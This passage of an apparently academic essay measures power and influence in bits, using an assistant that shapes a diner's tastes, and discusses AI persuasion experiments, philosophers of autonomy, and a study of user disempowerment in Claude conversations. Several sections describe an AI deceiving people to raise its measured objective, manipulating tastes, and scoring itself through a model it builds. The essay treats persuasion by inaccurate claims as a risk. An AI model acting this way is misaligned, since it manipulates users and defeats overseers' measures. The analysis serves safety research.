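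Real environments also contain friends, newspapers and rival persuaders, and dividing credit among them isn't straightforward. Lukes describes two people who can each get a third to change course and who both act at once, and he calls it pointless to ask which of them made the difference. Suppose two campaigns can each change a voter's mind with a single message. The first has 1 bit of influence over her if the second never sends its message, but 0 bits if the second always does, because her mind then changes whatever the first does. So when both always send their messages, each has 0 bits, even though the messages changed her mind.

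### A million minds and one vote

So far, each message has either worked for certain or not at all. Real persuasion changes probabilities. Suppose 50% of people support a proposal, and receiving a message raises that to 60%. The persuader decides whether to send the message to a particular person, and the outcome is whether she supports the proposal. The best mix is almost exactly half and half, which gives an overall probability of support of 55%. Writing $H(p)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$,

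$$I = H(0.55) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.5) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.6) \approx 0.9928 - 0.5 - 0.4855 = 0.0073 \text{ bits}.$$

This capacity is less than 1% of the one bit that complete control over her support would give. Capacity shrinks roughly with the square of the shift, so a message that raised support from 50% to 55% would have a capacity of only about 0.0018 bits. Small shifts count for more under POWER. If the persuader's rewards for her supporting and not supporting the proposal are independent and uniform, the persuader's POWER is 1/2 with no influence, about 0.517 with the ten-point message and 2/3 with complete control. The message therefore gives a tenth of the gain that complete control would.

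Now suppose the persuader can decide separately for each of a million people, who respond independently. The capacities of independent channels add up, so the persuader has a capacity of about 7,300 bits over the complete list of who supports the proposal.

It has far fewer bits over the number of supporters. That number averages 500,000 if nobody gets the message and 600,000 if everybody does, and it varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 495. The usual approximation for a channel with normally distributed noise gives

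$$\log_2\frac{100{,}000}{495\sqrt{2\pi e}} \approx 5.6 \text{ bits},$$

which is like a free choice among 49 totals.

If a simple majority decides the vote, the proposal has an even chance of passing without any messages and is practically certain to pass if everyone gets a message. This gives the persuader about 0.32 bits of power over the result. The calculation is the same as for the person whose efforts to like dish B worked half the time. If the persuader also has a message that lowers support to 40%, it can secure either result and has the full bit.

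| What counts as the outcome | Bits, message in favour only | Bits, messages for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Who supports the proposal, person by person | 7,300 | 29,000 |
| How many people support it | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Whether it passes | 0.32 | 1 |

The 7,300 bits are a real capacity in the information-theoretic sense. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that any capacity describes coding over many repeated uses of a channel. The persuader could in principle encode a text of about 900 characters in the pattern of supporters and opponents by choosing who gets the message, and someone with the full list and the code could read it.

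The sum is a misleading measure of power over the public, though. Suppose the persuader can only broadcast the message to everyone or to no one. Broadcasting wins the same 100,000 supporters on average, but the persuader now has two options and therefore 1 bit. The rest of the 7,300 bits came from choosing who received the message, not from persuading more people. Similarly, if the message raised support from 30% to 40%, the persuader would have nearly 8,000 bits over the list, but the proposal would fail whatever the persuader did.

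The sum doesn't measure whether a persuader gets what it wants, either. A message that backfires and lowers support from 50% to 40% has the same capacity as one that raises it to 60%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result about a person using an interface. If someone rewires the interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome, the outcomes still carry the same information about her goals, even though she never gets what she wants.

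Counting only the result of the vote has the opposite fault, because the persuader gets no credit for winning over 100,000 people if support rises from 30% to 40%. But those people may vote again, talk to their neighbours or give money. A longer horizon would include some of these effects in the score.

Counting minds as outcomes makes sense when measuring someone's influence over a particular person. To measure influence over a public decision, the modeller should calculate the capacity from the influencer's actions to that decision, over a period long enough to include later decisions that the same opinions affect. Adding up the bits for each person doesn't measure either kind of influence.

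### How far AI systems move people

The ten-point shift in the example is close to what researchers now measure for AI systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated it again. The conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic, which shows what people would have thought without the persuasion.

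The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions and had paid time to research them. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have said in their own past conversations.

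| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| AI systems | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

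The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply, with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and groups of persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive.

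Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. This bears on Lukes's uncertainty about rational persuasion. If false reasons work as well as true ones and the listener can't tell which are which, it is harder to say that the reasons, rather than the speaker, changed her mind.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This is good evidence that AI systems can change what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when little is at stake. It doesn't show that changed attitudes cause changed behaviour. The experiment used a different persuasion strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues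 cite earlier work in which AI systems' effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated. A modeller who estimates influence over conduct from changes in stated opinion could therefore be badly wrong.

Most of the change also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the positions again. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months.

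The same people were therefore clearly malleable over a quarter of an hour and much less so over most of a year. Capacity in bits shrinks with the square of the shift, so when the shift fell to about a seventh of its original size, capacity fell to about a fiftieth. If each point on the scale stood for one percentage point of support, starting from 50%, which is a rough simplification, the AI systems' capacity per person would have fallen from about 0.012 bits to 0.0003.

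The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the figures may not apply to people who would avoid such conversations, or to persuasion by someone they know. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. For an AI system that someone talks to every day, the effect of repetition could matter more than the effect of any single conversation.

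## Malleable goals as options for the person who holds them

A person whose tastes can change also gets a higher score, as long as she is the one changing them. In the dinner example, she has 1 bit if her taste is firm, and 2 bits if it is malleable and the assistant stays silent.

The score rises because each combination of dish and taste counts as a separate final state. A person with fixed tastes choosing among $n$ dishes can reach $n$ final states. If she can also cultivate a taste for any one of the dishes, she can reach $n \times n$, and her score doubles from $\log_2 n$ to $2\log_2 n$. With eight dishes, it goes from 3 bits to 6.

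People often want control over their own tastes and work for it. They train themselves to drink coffee without sugar, give up smoking, or take a course to enjoy music that used to bore them. Someone who succeeds probably cares more about that change than about what she eats on a given day, so there is a good case for counting this control in a measure of her power.

### Craving what isn't on the plate

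Most of the new outcomes are bad, however. Eight dishes and eight tastes make 64 combinations, and in 56 of them she eats one dish while craving another. Hardly anyone would try to bring those about, so they seem to inflate the count of her options.

Counting only the dinners she likes doesn't remove the gain, though. With two dishes, a firm person who likes A has one outcome and 0 bits, while a malleable person left alone has (A, A) and (B, B), which is 1 bit. Both scores drop by one bit, so the gap stays the same. Under POWER the gap grows slightly. If disliked dinners are worth nothing and liked ones have independent uniform rewards, the firm person has 1/2 and the malleable person 2/3, a difference of 1/6, compared with 2/15 when all four pairs have rewards.

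Whether the gap matters to her depends on her goals. If she only wants to like her dinner, liking and eating A is as good as liking and eating B, and a firm person with both dishes available can do just as well. If she would rather enjoy vegetables than enjoy hamburgers, malleability offers her something that no menu can, though her empowerment is 2 bits in both cases.

A changeable taste also helps when options disappear. If the kitchen runs out of A, someone with fixed tastes eats B and misses A, while someone with malleable tastes can come to like B, given some notice. People commonly adjust to disappointment this way, often without deciding to.

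### Planned tastes and sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes concludes that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this as his model of adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants shrink to fit what is available without their noticing. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1982) contrasts this with character planning, in which someone understands why she is frustrated and deliberately sets out to change what she wants. In Elster's example, a man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him, or he can cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Elster thought adaptation typically lowers the value people place on what is out of reach and tends to go too far, while planning aims to raise the value of what is within reach.

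Option-based measures capture part of this distinction. Suppose two people both start out liking A, and the kitchen serves only B tonight. The first drifts into liking whatever the kitchen serves, so she can reach only (B, B) and has 0 bits. The second can cultivate a taste for B or keep her taste for A, so she can reach (B, B) or (B, A) and has 1 bit. If the second comes to like B, both will be equally content with dinner, but only the second will have chosen her taste.

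The distinction disappears if the drift happens through a person's own actions. For example, she may have to read about B to come to like it, and may do so because missing A is unpleasant, without noticing that this is why. The score doesn't depend on motives, so she has the same 1 bit as someone who planned the whole change. It measures her capacity for character planning, whether or not she ever does any.

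In a footnote, Elster says that adaptive preferences reduce welfare and freedom but not power, because if you can bring about what you want, it doesn't matter how you came to want it. The same footnote mentions what Alvin Goldman, following Dahl, called the problem of the chameleon. If power means getting what you want, a person who always comes to want whatever was going to happen anyway looks very powerful. Option-based measures avoid this mistake because her actions make no difference to what happens, so she scores zero.

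The score can mislead if it is read as a measure of freedom. Elster proposes that, other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that she wants to do, is free to do and is free not to do. By that rule, being able to change her taste makes the diner freer only if she wants to change it and could also leave it alone. The second bit in her empowerment reflects her ability to change her taste or leave it alone, whether or not she wants to change it.

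Elster also tentatively suggests a sign that a change of taste was not autonomous. When the available options change, a preference may become indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but a preference shouldn't reverse. The fox may stop caring about grapes, but this shouldn't make him prefer strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. In the two-dish example, reversal is the only possible change because taste has two values. Adding a third value, liking both dishes equally, would let the example represent the mild adjustment that Elster approves of. It would also raise her score to $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, instead argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes doesn't. A single taste variable can't represent this difference, because coherence is a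 relation among many preferences.

Planning is also limited in practice because some states of mind are hard to bring about by trying directly. Elster cites Leslie Farber on "willing what cannot be willed", such as belief, sleep or happiness. If the diner's efforts to like B work only half the time, her control over her taste falls from 1 bit to about 0.32 bits, so counting the full second bit assumes more control than people usually have.

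### Longer menus and shorter ones

Economists study whether more options are better for someone whose tastes may change by looking at how she chooses between menus in the morning, knowing that she will choose a dish from the menu later. A standard chooser knows what she will want, so she judges a menu by its best item. If she would order A anyway, adding B does not make the menu better for her.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who never mind having extra options and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. His theorem gives conditions under which such a person acts as if she were unsure of her own future tastes. In the usual form of the model, the value of a menu $M$ is

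$$U(M) = \sum_s \pi_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x),$$

where $\pi_s$ is the probability that she will have taste $s$ and $u_s(x)$ is how much she would then value dish $x$. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that she will want A tonight and a 30% chance that she will want B, and a dinner is worth 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't. A restaurant serving only A is worth 0.7 to her, one serving only B is worth 0.3, and one serving both is worth 1.

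Like POWER, this formula takes the best available result for each possible goal and averages over the goals, but the probabilities are her own expectations. It may be better to base the goal distribution on these expectations than on mathematical convenience. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) showed that when she chooses from a richer set of menus than Kreps used, her choices determine an essentially unique set of future tastes that she acts as if she expects. In principle, then, a modeller could learn from her behaviour which tastes to include, instead of deciding how finely to divide them.

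A person's expectations about her future tastes may be wrong. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compared the tastes implied by someone's choice of menu with those implied by what she later picks. They worked out the conditions under which the two match, and those under which she has completely overlooked some tastes that do turn up. Someone who doesn't expect an advertisement to work on her could overlook the taste it creates.

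Kreps's model supports counting dishes, but it gives much less support to the second bit. The diner who is unsure of her taste values the menu with both dishes at 1, and a diner who knows she will want A also values a menu with only A at 1. Being changeable makes the extra dish more useful to the first diner, but it doesn't make her better off than the second. The formula is also the same whether she will choose tonight's taste herself or an advertiser will choose it for her.

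Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, modelled someone who would rather have fewer options. In the morning, she wants a vegetarian lunch, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She therefore prefers a vegetarian restaurant to one that serves both. In their model, the value of a menu is

$$U(M) = \max_{x \in M}\left[u(x) + v(x)\right] - \max_{y \in M} v(y),$$

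where $u$ is how she ranks meals when she can commit to one in advance and $v$ is how tempting each meal is. The gap between the temptation of the most tempting item on the menu and that of the meal she picks is the cost of self-control.

For example, let the vegetarian meal have $u = 10$ and $v = 0$, and the hamburger $u = 4$ and $v = 3$. If both are on the menu, she compares totals of 10 and 7 and orders the vegetarian meal, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. A menu with the vegetarian meal alone is worth 10, and one with the hamburger alone is worth 4. If the hamburger's temptation rises to 8, she compares 10 with 12 and orders the hamburger. The menu with both is then worth 4, the same as the hamburger alone. Her empowerment over lunch is 1 bit with both meals available and 0 bits at the vegetarian restaurant, where she is better off.

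The result depends on what a craving is. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that her preferences stay the same between morning and lunchtime, and that the craving either makes resisting unpleasant or overpowers her. An older tradition, beginning with Robert Strotz in 1955, assumes that she wants different things at the two times. Removing the hamburger then helps her morning self but harms her lunchtime self, so it isn't clear that she is better off. If she always gives in to temptation, both theories predict the same behaviour, so watching her eat can't show which is right. A modeller who records "wants a hamburger" in the preference variable at noon has adopted Strotz's assumption, perhaps without meaning to.

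Adding options could do more harm than Gul and Pesendorfer's model allows. One of their axioms implies that combining two menus never produces a menu worse than both. They acknowledge that this would fail if temptations accumulated, making a larger menu harder to resist as a whole. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the axiom rules out plausible forms of temptation, including some that may matter in applications, and propose alternatives.

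The earlier model by Dekel and colleagues allows one person to want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others. She might want a long list of main courses but no desserts on offer. An option count treats the desserts as a gain, just like the main courses. Determining whether each option should count as a gain or a loss would require information about which future tastes she welcomes.

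### Making a taste firmer on purpose

A person who expects temptation can limit which dishes she can get or make her taste firm. In the dinner example, if she books a table at a restaurant that serves only A, she can still reach (A, A) and (A, B). If she makes her taste for A firm, she can reach (A, A) and (B, A). Either precaution lowers her score from 2 bits to 1, although she may spend the evening craving B at the restaurant and won't if her taste is firm. An assistant that maximised her empowerment over dish and taste would have a reason to discourage both precautions, so it would serve someone trying to quit smoking poorly.

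Elster calls the deliberate restriction of one's own options precommitment. He says some people marry to create a barrier against leaving each other on a whim, while others avoid marriage to be certain that their love doesn't come from a lack of alternatives. He warns that a restriction can shape the preferences that were the reason for it. But he also sees a drawback in keeping too many options open. People brought up in the countryside every second year would make a better informed choice between country and city life, but in his view they would have "less substance as persons".

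The loss of a bit also depends on when the modeller takes the measurement. If it is taken before she commits to a taste, her score includes the option of firming up that taste. This matters most when someone else is influencing her. Suppose the assistant names A or B at random every evening, and a malleable person comes to like whichever it names. With no defence, she has only her 1 bit over the dish. If she can decide beforehand to hold on to her taste for A, she will like A for certain when she does so and half the time when she doesn't. This gives her about 0.32 bits of control over her taste, in addition to the bit for the dish. If she could hold on to either taste at will, she would have the full 2 bits whatever the assistant said.

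### Who controls the channel

Malleability counts as a person's own power only if her actions control the channel that changes her taste and nobody else can overwrite the result. If others overwrite it some of the time, the share of control she loses is larger than the share of the time they interfere. If the assistant insists on A one evening in ten, at random, her control over her taste drops from 1 bit to 0.76 bits. At one evening in four, it drops to 0.56 bits, a loss of nearly half.

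She can control the channel and still have help changing her goals. Someone who takes a wine course lets a teacher change her palate, but she chose the course and can stop going. In the same way, an assistant that praises B only when she has asked it to is a way for her to change her own taste.

The diner does need to know that the channel is there. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Roger Crisp's example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, after which the audience comes out wanting some. Colburn calls an influence covert if it could not explain the person's preference once she knew about it, and he thinks the fox's change of heart about the grapes is covert too. He doesn't object to unconscious influence in general, since few people deliberately cultivate a desire for food or sleep. A covert influence is a problem for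 the diner's control because she can't decide to block a message she doesn't know she is receiving.

These conditions determine whose power the malleability is, but not whether the resulting taste is autonomous. According to Colburn, Elster considered defining autonomous people as those who control how their desires are formed, but rejected it as unsatisfactory. For example, a woman raised to want to be obedient might have excellent control over her tastes and use it to make herself more obedient.

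The usual calculation of empowerment doesn't check the second condition properly, because it takes other people's behaviour as given. An assistant that could change her taste with a word but stays quiet leaves her with 2 bits, the same score she would have if it couldn't speak. A modeller can correct for this by also calculating her lowest score over everything the assistant might do.

| The person | Bits if the assistant is silent | Bits if it names A or B at random | Lowest score, whatever it does |
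|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malleable, no defence | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Malleable, can hold on to her taste for A | 2 | 1.32 | 1 |
| Malleable, can hold on to either taste | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If she can hold on to only a taste for A, that doesn't help her in the worst case, because an assistant that always says "A" gives her that taste whatever she does. She keeps the second bit only if she can hold on to either taste, in which case she can change her taste but no one else can.

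## Whether the influenced person loses power

When the person in the dinner example becomes malleable, the assistant gains 1 bit of power over the dish. Her own score stays at 1 bit because the modeller sets her order from outside. The assistant may have talked her into wanting B, but if the modeller makes her order A, she still gets A.

Other kinds of interference do lower her score. If the assistant locked B in a cupboard, she would have only one possible outcome, so her score would be 0 bits. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv simulated agents with solid bodies moving around a grid. Agents so bulky that they collided most of the time had less empowerment.

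Withholding information from her can also lower her score. Suppose the menu lists the two dishes by number, and the kitchen shuffles the numbers every night. If she can see which number is which, she has 1 bit. If she can't, each number brings dish A half the time, so her order carries no information about her dinner and she has 0 bits. An assistant that told her at random which number was which would therefore reduce her score to 0 bits. One that always swapped the numbers would leave it at 1 bit, as with the rewired interface, although she would get the wrong dish until she noticed.

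### Potential control and actual control

Empowerment leaves out the diner's taste by design. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, calls empowerment a "potential quantity" and distinguishes it from the actual information flow, which is what the agent sends with the controller it has. A controller is whatever turns the agent's circumstances into actions. Empowerment depends on the limits on the controller, such as the agent's body and the information it can get, but not on what the controller does within those limits. The diner's taste is part of her controller but not one of those limits, so changing it doesn't change her empowerment.

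The obvious alternative is to score her exercised control. Let $X$ be her order, $Y$ the dish that arrives and $M$ the assistant's message. The information that her order adds about the dish, for someone who already knows the message, is

$$I(X;Y\mid M) = H(Y\mid M) - H(Y\mid X,M).$$

Suppose the assistant says "A" or "B" at random each evening, and she comes to like that dish and orders it. Anyone who knows the message can predict the dish, so both terms are zero and her order adds 0 bits. If we left the message out of the calculation, she would score 1 bit, because her orders vary and the dish always matches them, even though her order only passes on what the assistant picked.

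This score would seem to record the loss that empowerment misses. It gives odd results for other people, though.

| The diner | Empowerment over the dish (bits) | What her order adds once the message is known (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the assistant, and wants A or B equally often depending on her mood | 1 | 1 |
| Comes to like whichever dish the assistant names, and always orders it | 1 | 0 |
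| The same, but orders the other dish by mistake one time in ten | 1 | 0.47 |
| Firm, and always orders A | 1 | 0 |

Exercised control falls from 1 bit to 0 if the assistant's messages replace the diner's own moods. But a firm person who eats her favourite dish every night also scores 0, even though nobody has taken anything from her. The malleable diner gets 0.47 bits for occasionally ordering the wrong dish, because the formula counts mistakes the same way as decisions. The score measures how much of the variation in what a diner eats comes from her, and someone with settled tastes varies her dinners little.

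It also misses influence that never varies, such as an assistant saying "B" every evening for years. To find that influence, a researcher would have to change the message and see whether her order changed.

### Counting the goals she would attain

The goal-attainment measure that Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2025 is in between. Like POWER, it considers goals a person might have, whatever she actually wants. But it uses a model of how she would really behave if she had each goal, which may include habits, mistakes and things she has been led to believe. For each possible goal $g$, let $C_g$ be the probability that she attains it when she acts as she would if it were hers. Her score in bits is

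$$W = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

In the full version, goals also count for less the longer they take to reach, but the calculations here ignore that. If she can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty, each term is 1 and the score is $\log_2 k$, the same as her empowerment.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives the formula from a list of axioms. Heitzig and Potham want the score for two unrelated situations together to equal the sum of their separate scores, which leads to the logarithm. They also want a person to count as more powerful when she can choose between two certain results than when she can only choose between two coin tosses, which requires the exponent $\zeta$ to be greater than 1.

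Heitzig and Potham suggest setting $\zeta$ to 2, partly for symmetry. Someone who gets the same dish whatever she does scores 0 bits. If a coin toss decides her dish whatever she does, she attains each of two goals half the time, which gives $\log_2(2 \times 0.25) = -1$ bit. A free choice between the two dishes gives 1 bit, equally far above zero. Heitzig and Potham interpret the negative score as meaning that chance has all the power and the person has none.

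We can now score the diner, counting "eat A" and "eat B" as her possible goals. Suppose the assistant says "B" and this changes what she wants. When the modeller sets her goal to "eat A", she orders A and gets it, and likewise for B. She achieves each goal with probability 1, so her score is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, the same as before the assistant spoke. The goal the assistant gave her doesn't affect the score, because the modeller sets her goal in each case.

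Now suppose the message changes what she orders, whatever she wants. She might be too embarrassed to contradict the assistant, or be in the habit of repeating its suggestion to the waiter. Then she orders B even when her goal is to eat A. She always attains "eat B" and never attains "eat A", so her score is $\log_2(0 + 1) = 0$ bits. If she gives in on half of all evenings and otherwise orders what she wants, she attains "eat A" half the time and "eat B" always. With an exponent of 2, her score is then $\log_2(0.25 + 1)$, or about 0.32 bits.

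| What the assistant's "B" changes | Empowerment over the dish (bits) | Goal-attainment score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| What she wants | 1 | 1 |
| What she orders on half of all evenings, whatever she wants | 1 | 0.32 |
| What she orders every evening, whatever she wants | 1 | 0 |

These scores assume the assistant has already said "B". If it has not yet spoken and will name a dish at random, a person who always obeys achieves each goal half the time and scores −1 bit. She scores lower than someone who knows she will be told to order B, because the measure penalises uncertainty.

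Influence can also make someone choose less carefully. Heitzig and Potham often assume that people are most likely, but not certain, to pick the action that best serves their goal, and they let this reliability depend on the situation. If the diner orders the dish she wants 88% of the time, her score is about 0.63 bits. If the assistant hurries her and she orders it only 73% of the time, her score is about 0.10 bits, although both dishes are still available and her taste hasn't changed.

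This measure can therefore record losses that empowerment can't. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step choice by a fully rational person, with an exponent of 1, the goal-attainment score is never below empowerment. They note that this result fails if the model allows people to be less than rational. For example, the obedient diner has 1 bit of empowerment but a goal-attainment score of 0.

### The same dinner under two models

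Whether the diner has lost anything now depends on how the modeller describes the influence. In each case she hears "B" and eats B, so a record of messages and orders doesn't show whether her taste changed or only her order. We would need evidence about what she wanted, such as whether she enjoyed the meal, left half of it and said she didn't know why she ordered it, or went back to ordering A on evenings when the assistant was away.

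The score also depends on which goals are listed. Suppose A is the healthier dish, B is the cheaper one, and the assistant falsely tells her that B is healthier. If the listed goals are "eat A" and "eat B", she appears to have come to want B, and her score is 1 bit. If they are "eat the healthier dish" and "eat the cheaper dish", she orders B for both, achieves only the second, and scores 0. The second list describes her better, because the lie didn't change what she was after. But to use it, the modeller must know which of her goals are means to other goals.

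Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper assumes that a person's goals might change at any time, and has the AI system average over goals drawn at random. They chose this to make the system more willing to accept correction. As a result, giving someone a particular goal neither raises nor lowers the score the system maximises, so its objective gives it no reason to avoid changing her taste while pursuing something else.

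The system's own model also determines whether its influence counts as changing a person's goals or her conduct. Both papers warn that building this model badly could lead to "wishful thinking", and both single out the assumptions about how people behave. If the system treated every change in a person's orders as a change in her goals, it would never record a loss of power, however much it pressured her. So it would be risky to let the system build the model that scores it.

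### False beliefs that raise the score

False beliefs lower the score when they stop people from attaining their goals, as with the healthier dish. Heitzig and Potham point out that false beliefs can also raise the score. Their system might mislead people about each other's behaviour when correct beliefs would leave everyone less able to attain their goals, such as when people would all benefit from cooperating but don't trust each other to do it.

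For example, suppose two neighbours can share a stew if both bring vegetables. Each expects the other to bring none, so neither brings any, even if she wants stew. If the possible goals are "stew" and "no stew", each neighbour can attain only "no stew" and scores 0 bits. An assistant then assures each of them that the other will certainly bring vegetables, although it doesn't know whether she will. Each now brings vegetables if she wants stew. The measure averages over the other person's possible goals, so a neighbour who wants stew gets it half the time, and the assurance has raised both scores to about 0.32 bits.

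Heitzig and Potham write that it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since the system would produce them only when they increase the measured total of human power. As a possible remedy, they suggest penalising the system for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the system predicts they will do. This penalty would discourage the lie about the vegetables, but it wouldn't discourage the system from changing what people want, because tastes aren't predictions and can't be inaccurate in the same way.

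The neighbours may well be glad of the stew, and many people would forgive the assistant. But if being deceived is itself a loss of power, even when things turn out well, the goal-attainment measure omits that loss.

### If the options are all still there

The calculations assume a view about what matters to a person. On one view, only her options matter, so a diner who can still order either dish has lost nothing. The economist Robert Sugden defends a criterion of this kind in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Behavioural economists have found that people's choices depend on things like how a menu is laid out, and some try to identify the true preferences underneath. Sugden doubts that such preferences exist. Godden, in his review, quotes him as attaching importance to people's opportunities "without explicit reference to individuals' preferences". Sugden thinks more opportunity is better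 for a person, from her own point of view, whatever she turns out to want.

Sugden bases his criterion on the idea of a responsible agent, who regards her past and future choices as her own even if her tastes change between them. If a diner liked dish A yesterday and orders dish B today, the criterion doesn't require anyone, including her, to decide which is her real preference. This is attractive because we don't usually think that a friend who praises a dish has taken something from us, and an outsider who insists that we still really want A may be more domineering than the friend.

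In *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage*, however, Sugden (2010) argues that measuring the contents of someone's set of options misses open-ended aspects of opportunity, and he proposes an approach that doesn't require listing the options. He is also writing about what is good for people, not about power. Saying that the diner keeps all her power therefore extends his view, but the extension is natural because he gives no weight to changes in her preferences.

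The best objection to the view that the influenced person keeps her power is that an option is worth little to her if someone else decides whether she will want it. Suppose the assistant recommends dish A every evening for a year, and the diner never orders dish B. B was always on the menu, but she would have ordered it only if the assistant had recommended it, so in practice only the assistant could use that option.

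Sugden could reply that a diner with firm tastes who loves A never orders B either, and we don't say that she lacks the option. The two diners have the same menu and eat the same dinners, so they can differ only in where their tastes come from. I think anyone who holds that the malleable diner has lost something must therefore hold that the source of a taste matters, and Sugden's criterion is meant to avoid such judgements.

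The economist Christian Schubert argued that Sugden's criterion overlooks people who want to develop themselves by restricting their own future options. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden replied that a responsible agent can pursue self-development, and that wishes for self-constraint are less common than Schubert suggests. That may be right about locking a cupboard or a savings account, but it is less clearly right about someone who talks every day to an assistant that can change her tastes, since she has an obvious reason to want them protected.

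*Taking psychology seriously*, a critique in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction that makes too little use of psychology. It relies on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to experience their actions as their own, and to be competent and connected to others. On that theory, two people with identical menus can differ in a way that matters if one feels pressured and the other doesn't. But a diner who doesn't notice the assistant's influence wouldn't feel pressured, so her experience might not reveal it either.

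### If the wants have to be her own

The opposing view is that a person has power only if she formed her wants in an acceptable way. The philosopher John Christman has given an influential account of which ways are acceptable, although he writes about autonomy, not power. He holds that whether a desire is someone's own depends on its history. Roughly, it is her own only if she wouldn't have resisted the process that produced it had she paid attention to that process. She must also have been able to reflect on the process without interference, and she must not be deceiving herself.

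This test distinguishes cases that have the same bit count. Suppose the assistant persuades the diner to like B by describing how the cook makes it, and she wouldn't mind learning that this changed her taste. Then the taste is hers, and she has lost no power. If the assistant instead changed her taste by exploiting her loneliness, and she would have walked away had she noticed, the taste isn't hers, even if she enjoys B just as much.

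Christman's test is seriously flawed as a test of power because people can be very powerful in pursuing wants that aren't their own. A general raised on propaganda might be appalled to learn how he came to want to conquer his neighbours. His ambition would then fail the test, but his army would be no smaller and he could still conquer them. An account that ties power to acceptably formed wants would wrongly imply that he lacks this power.

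One answer is that the general has power over his neighbours, while whoever shaped him has power over the general. This seems right to me, but it replaces the claim that he has no power with the narrower claim that he lacks power over what he wants. The diner may also lack that power while keeping all her power over the dishes.

The test is also hard to apply when the influence is thorough. A persuader who can change the diner's taste might also change how she feels about the change. Christman's requirement that nothing interfere with her reflection is meant to exclude such cases. But an observer then has to distinguish influences that interfere with reflection from those that merely inform it, which is much the same question the test was supposed to answer. Lukes faces a similar difficulty in identifying people's real interests.

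### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of loss in real conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values.

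They stress that this definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities", so it differs from empowerment in the same way as exercised control does. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect her position, she is disempowered, even though she could have written a better one herself.

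They use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, so a change of taste in food wouldn't usually count. If the diner in our example switched from rice to noodles because the assistant suggested it, she would be no less empowered in their sense. If she were a committed vegetarian and the assistant got her to order beef, she would be less empowered. Their definition resembles Christman's view in that it depends on whether judgments are authentic, but it doesn't include a test of how the values themselves arose. They hold that each person must discover her values for herself.

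The sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read, rate and summarize the transcripts. A small model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

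Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the main ratings measure the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who repeatedly asks whether she is a good person and accepts the answer risks replacing her own values with the AI system's. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret.

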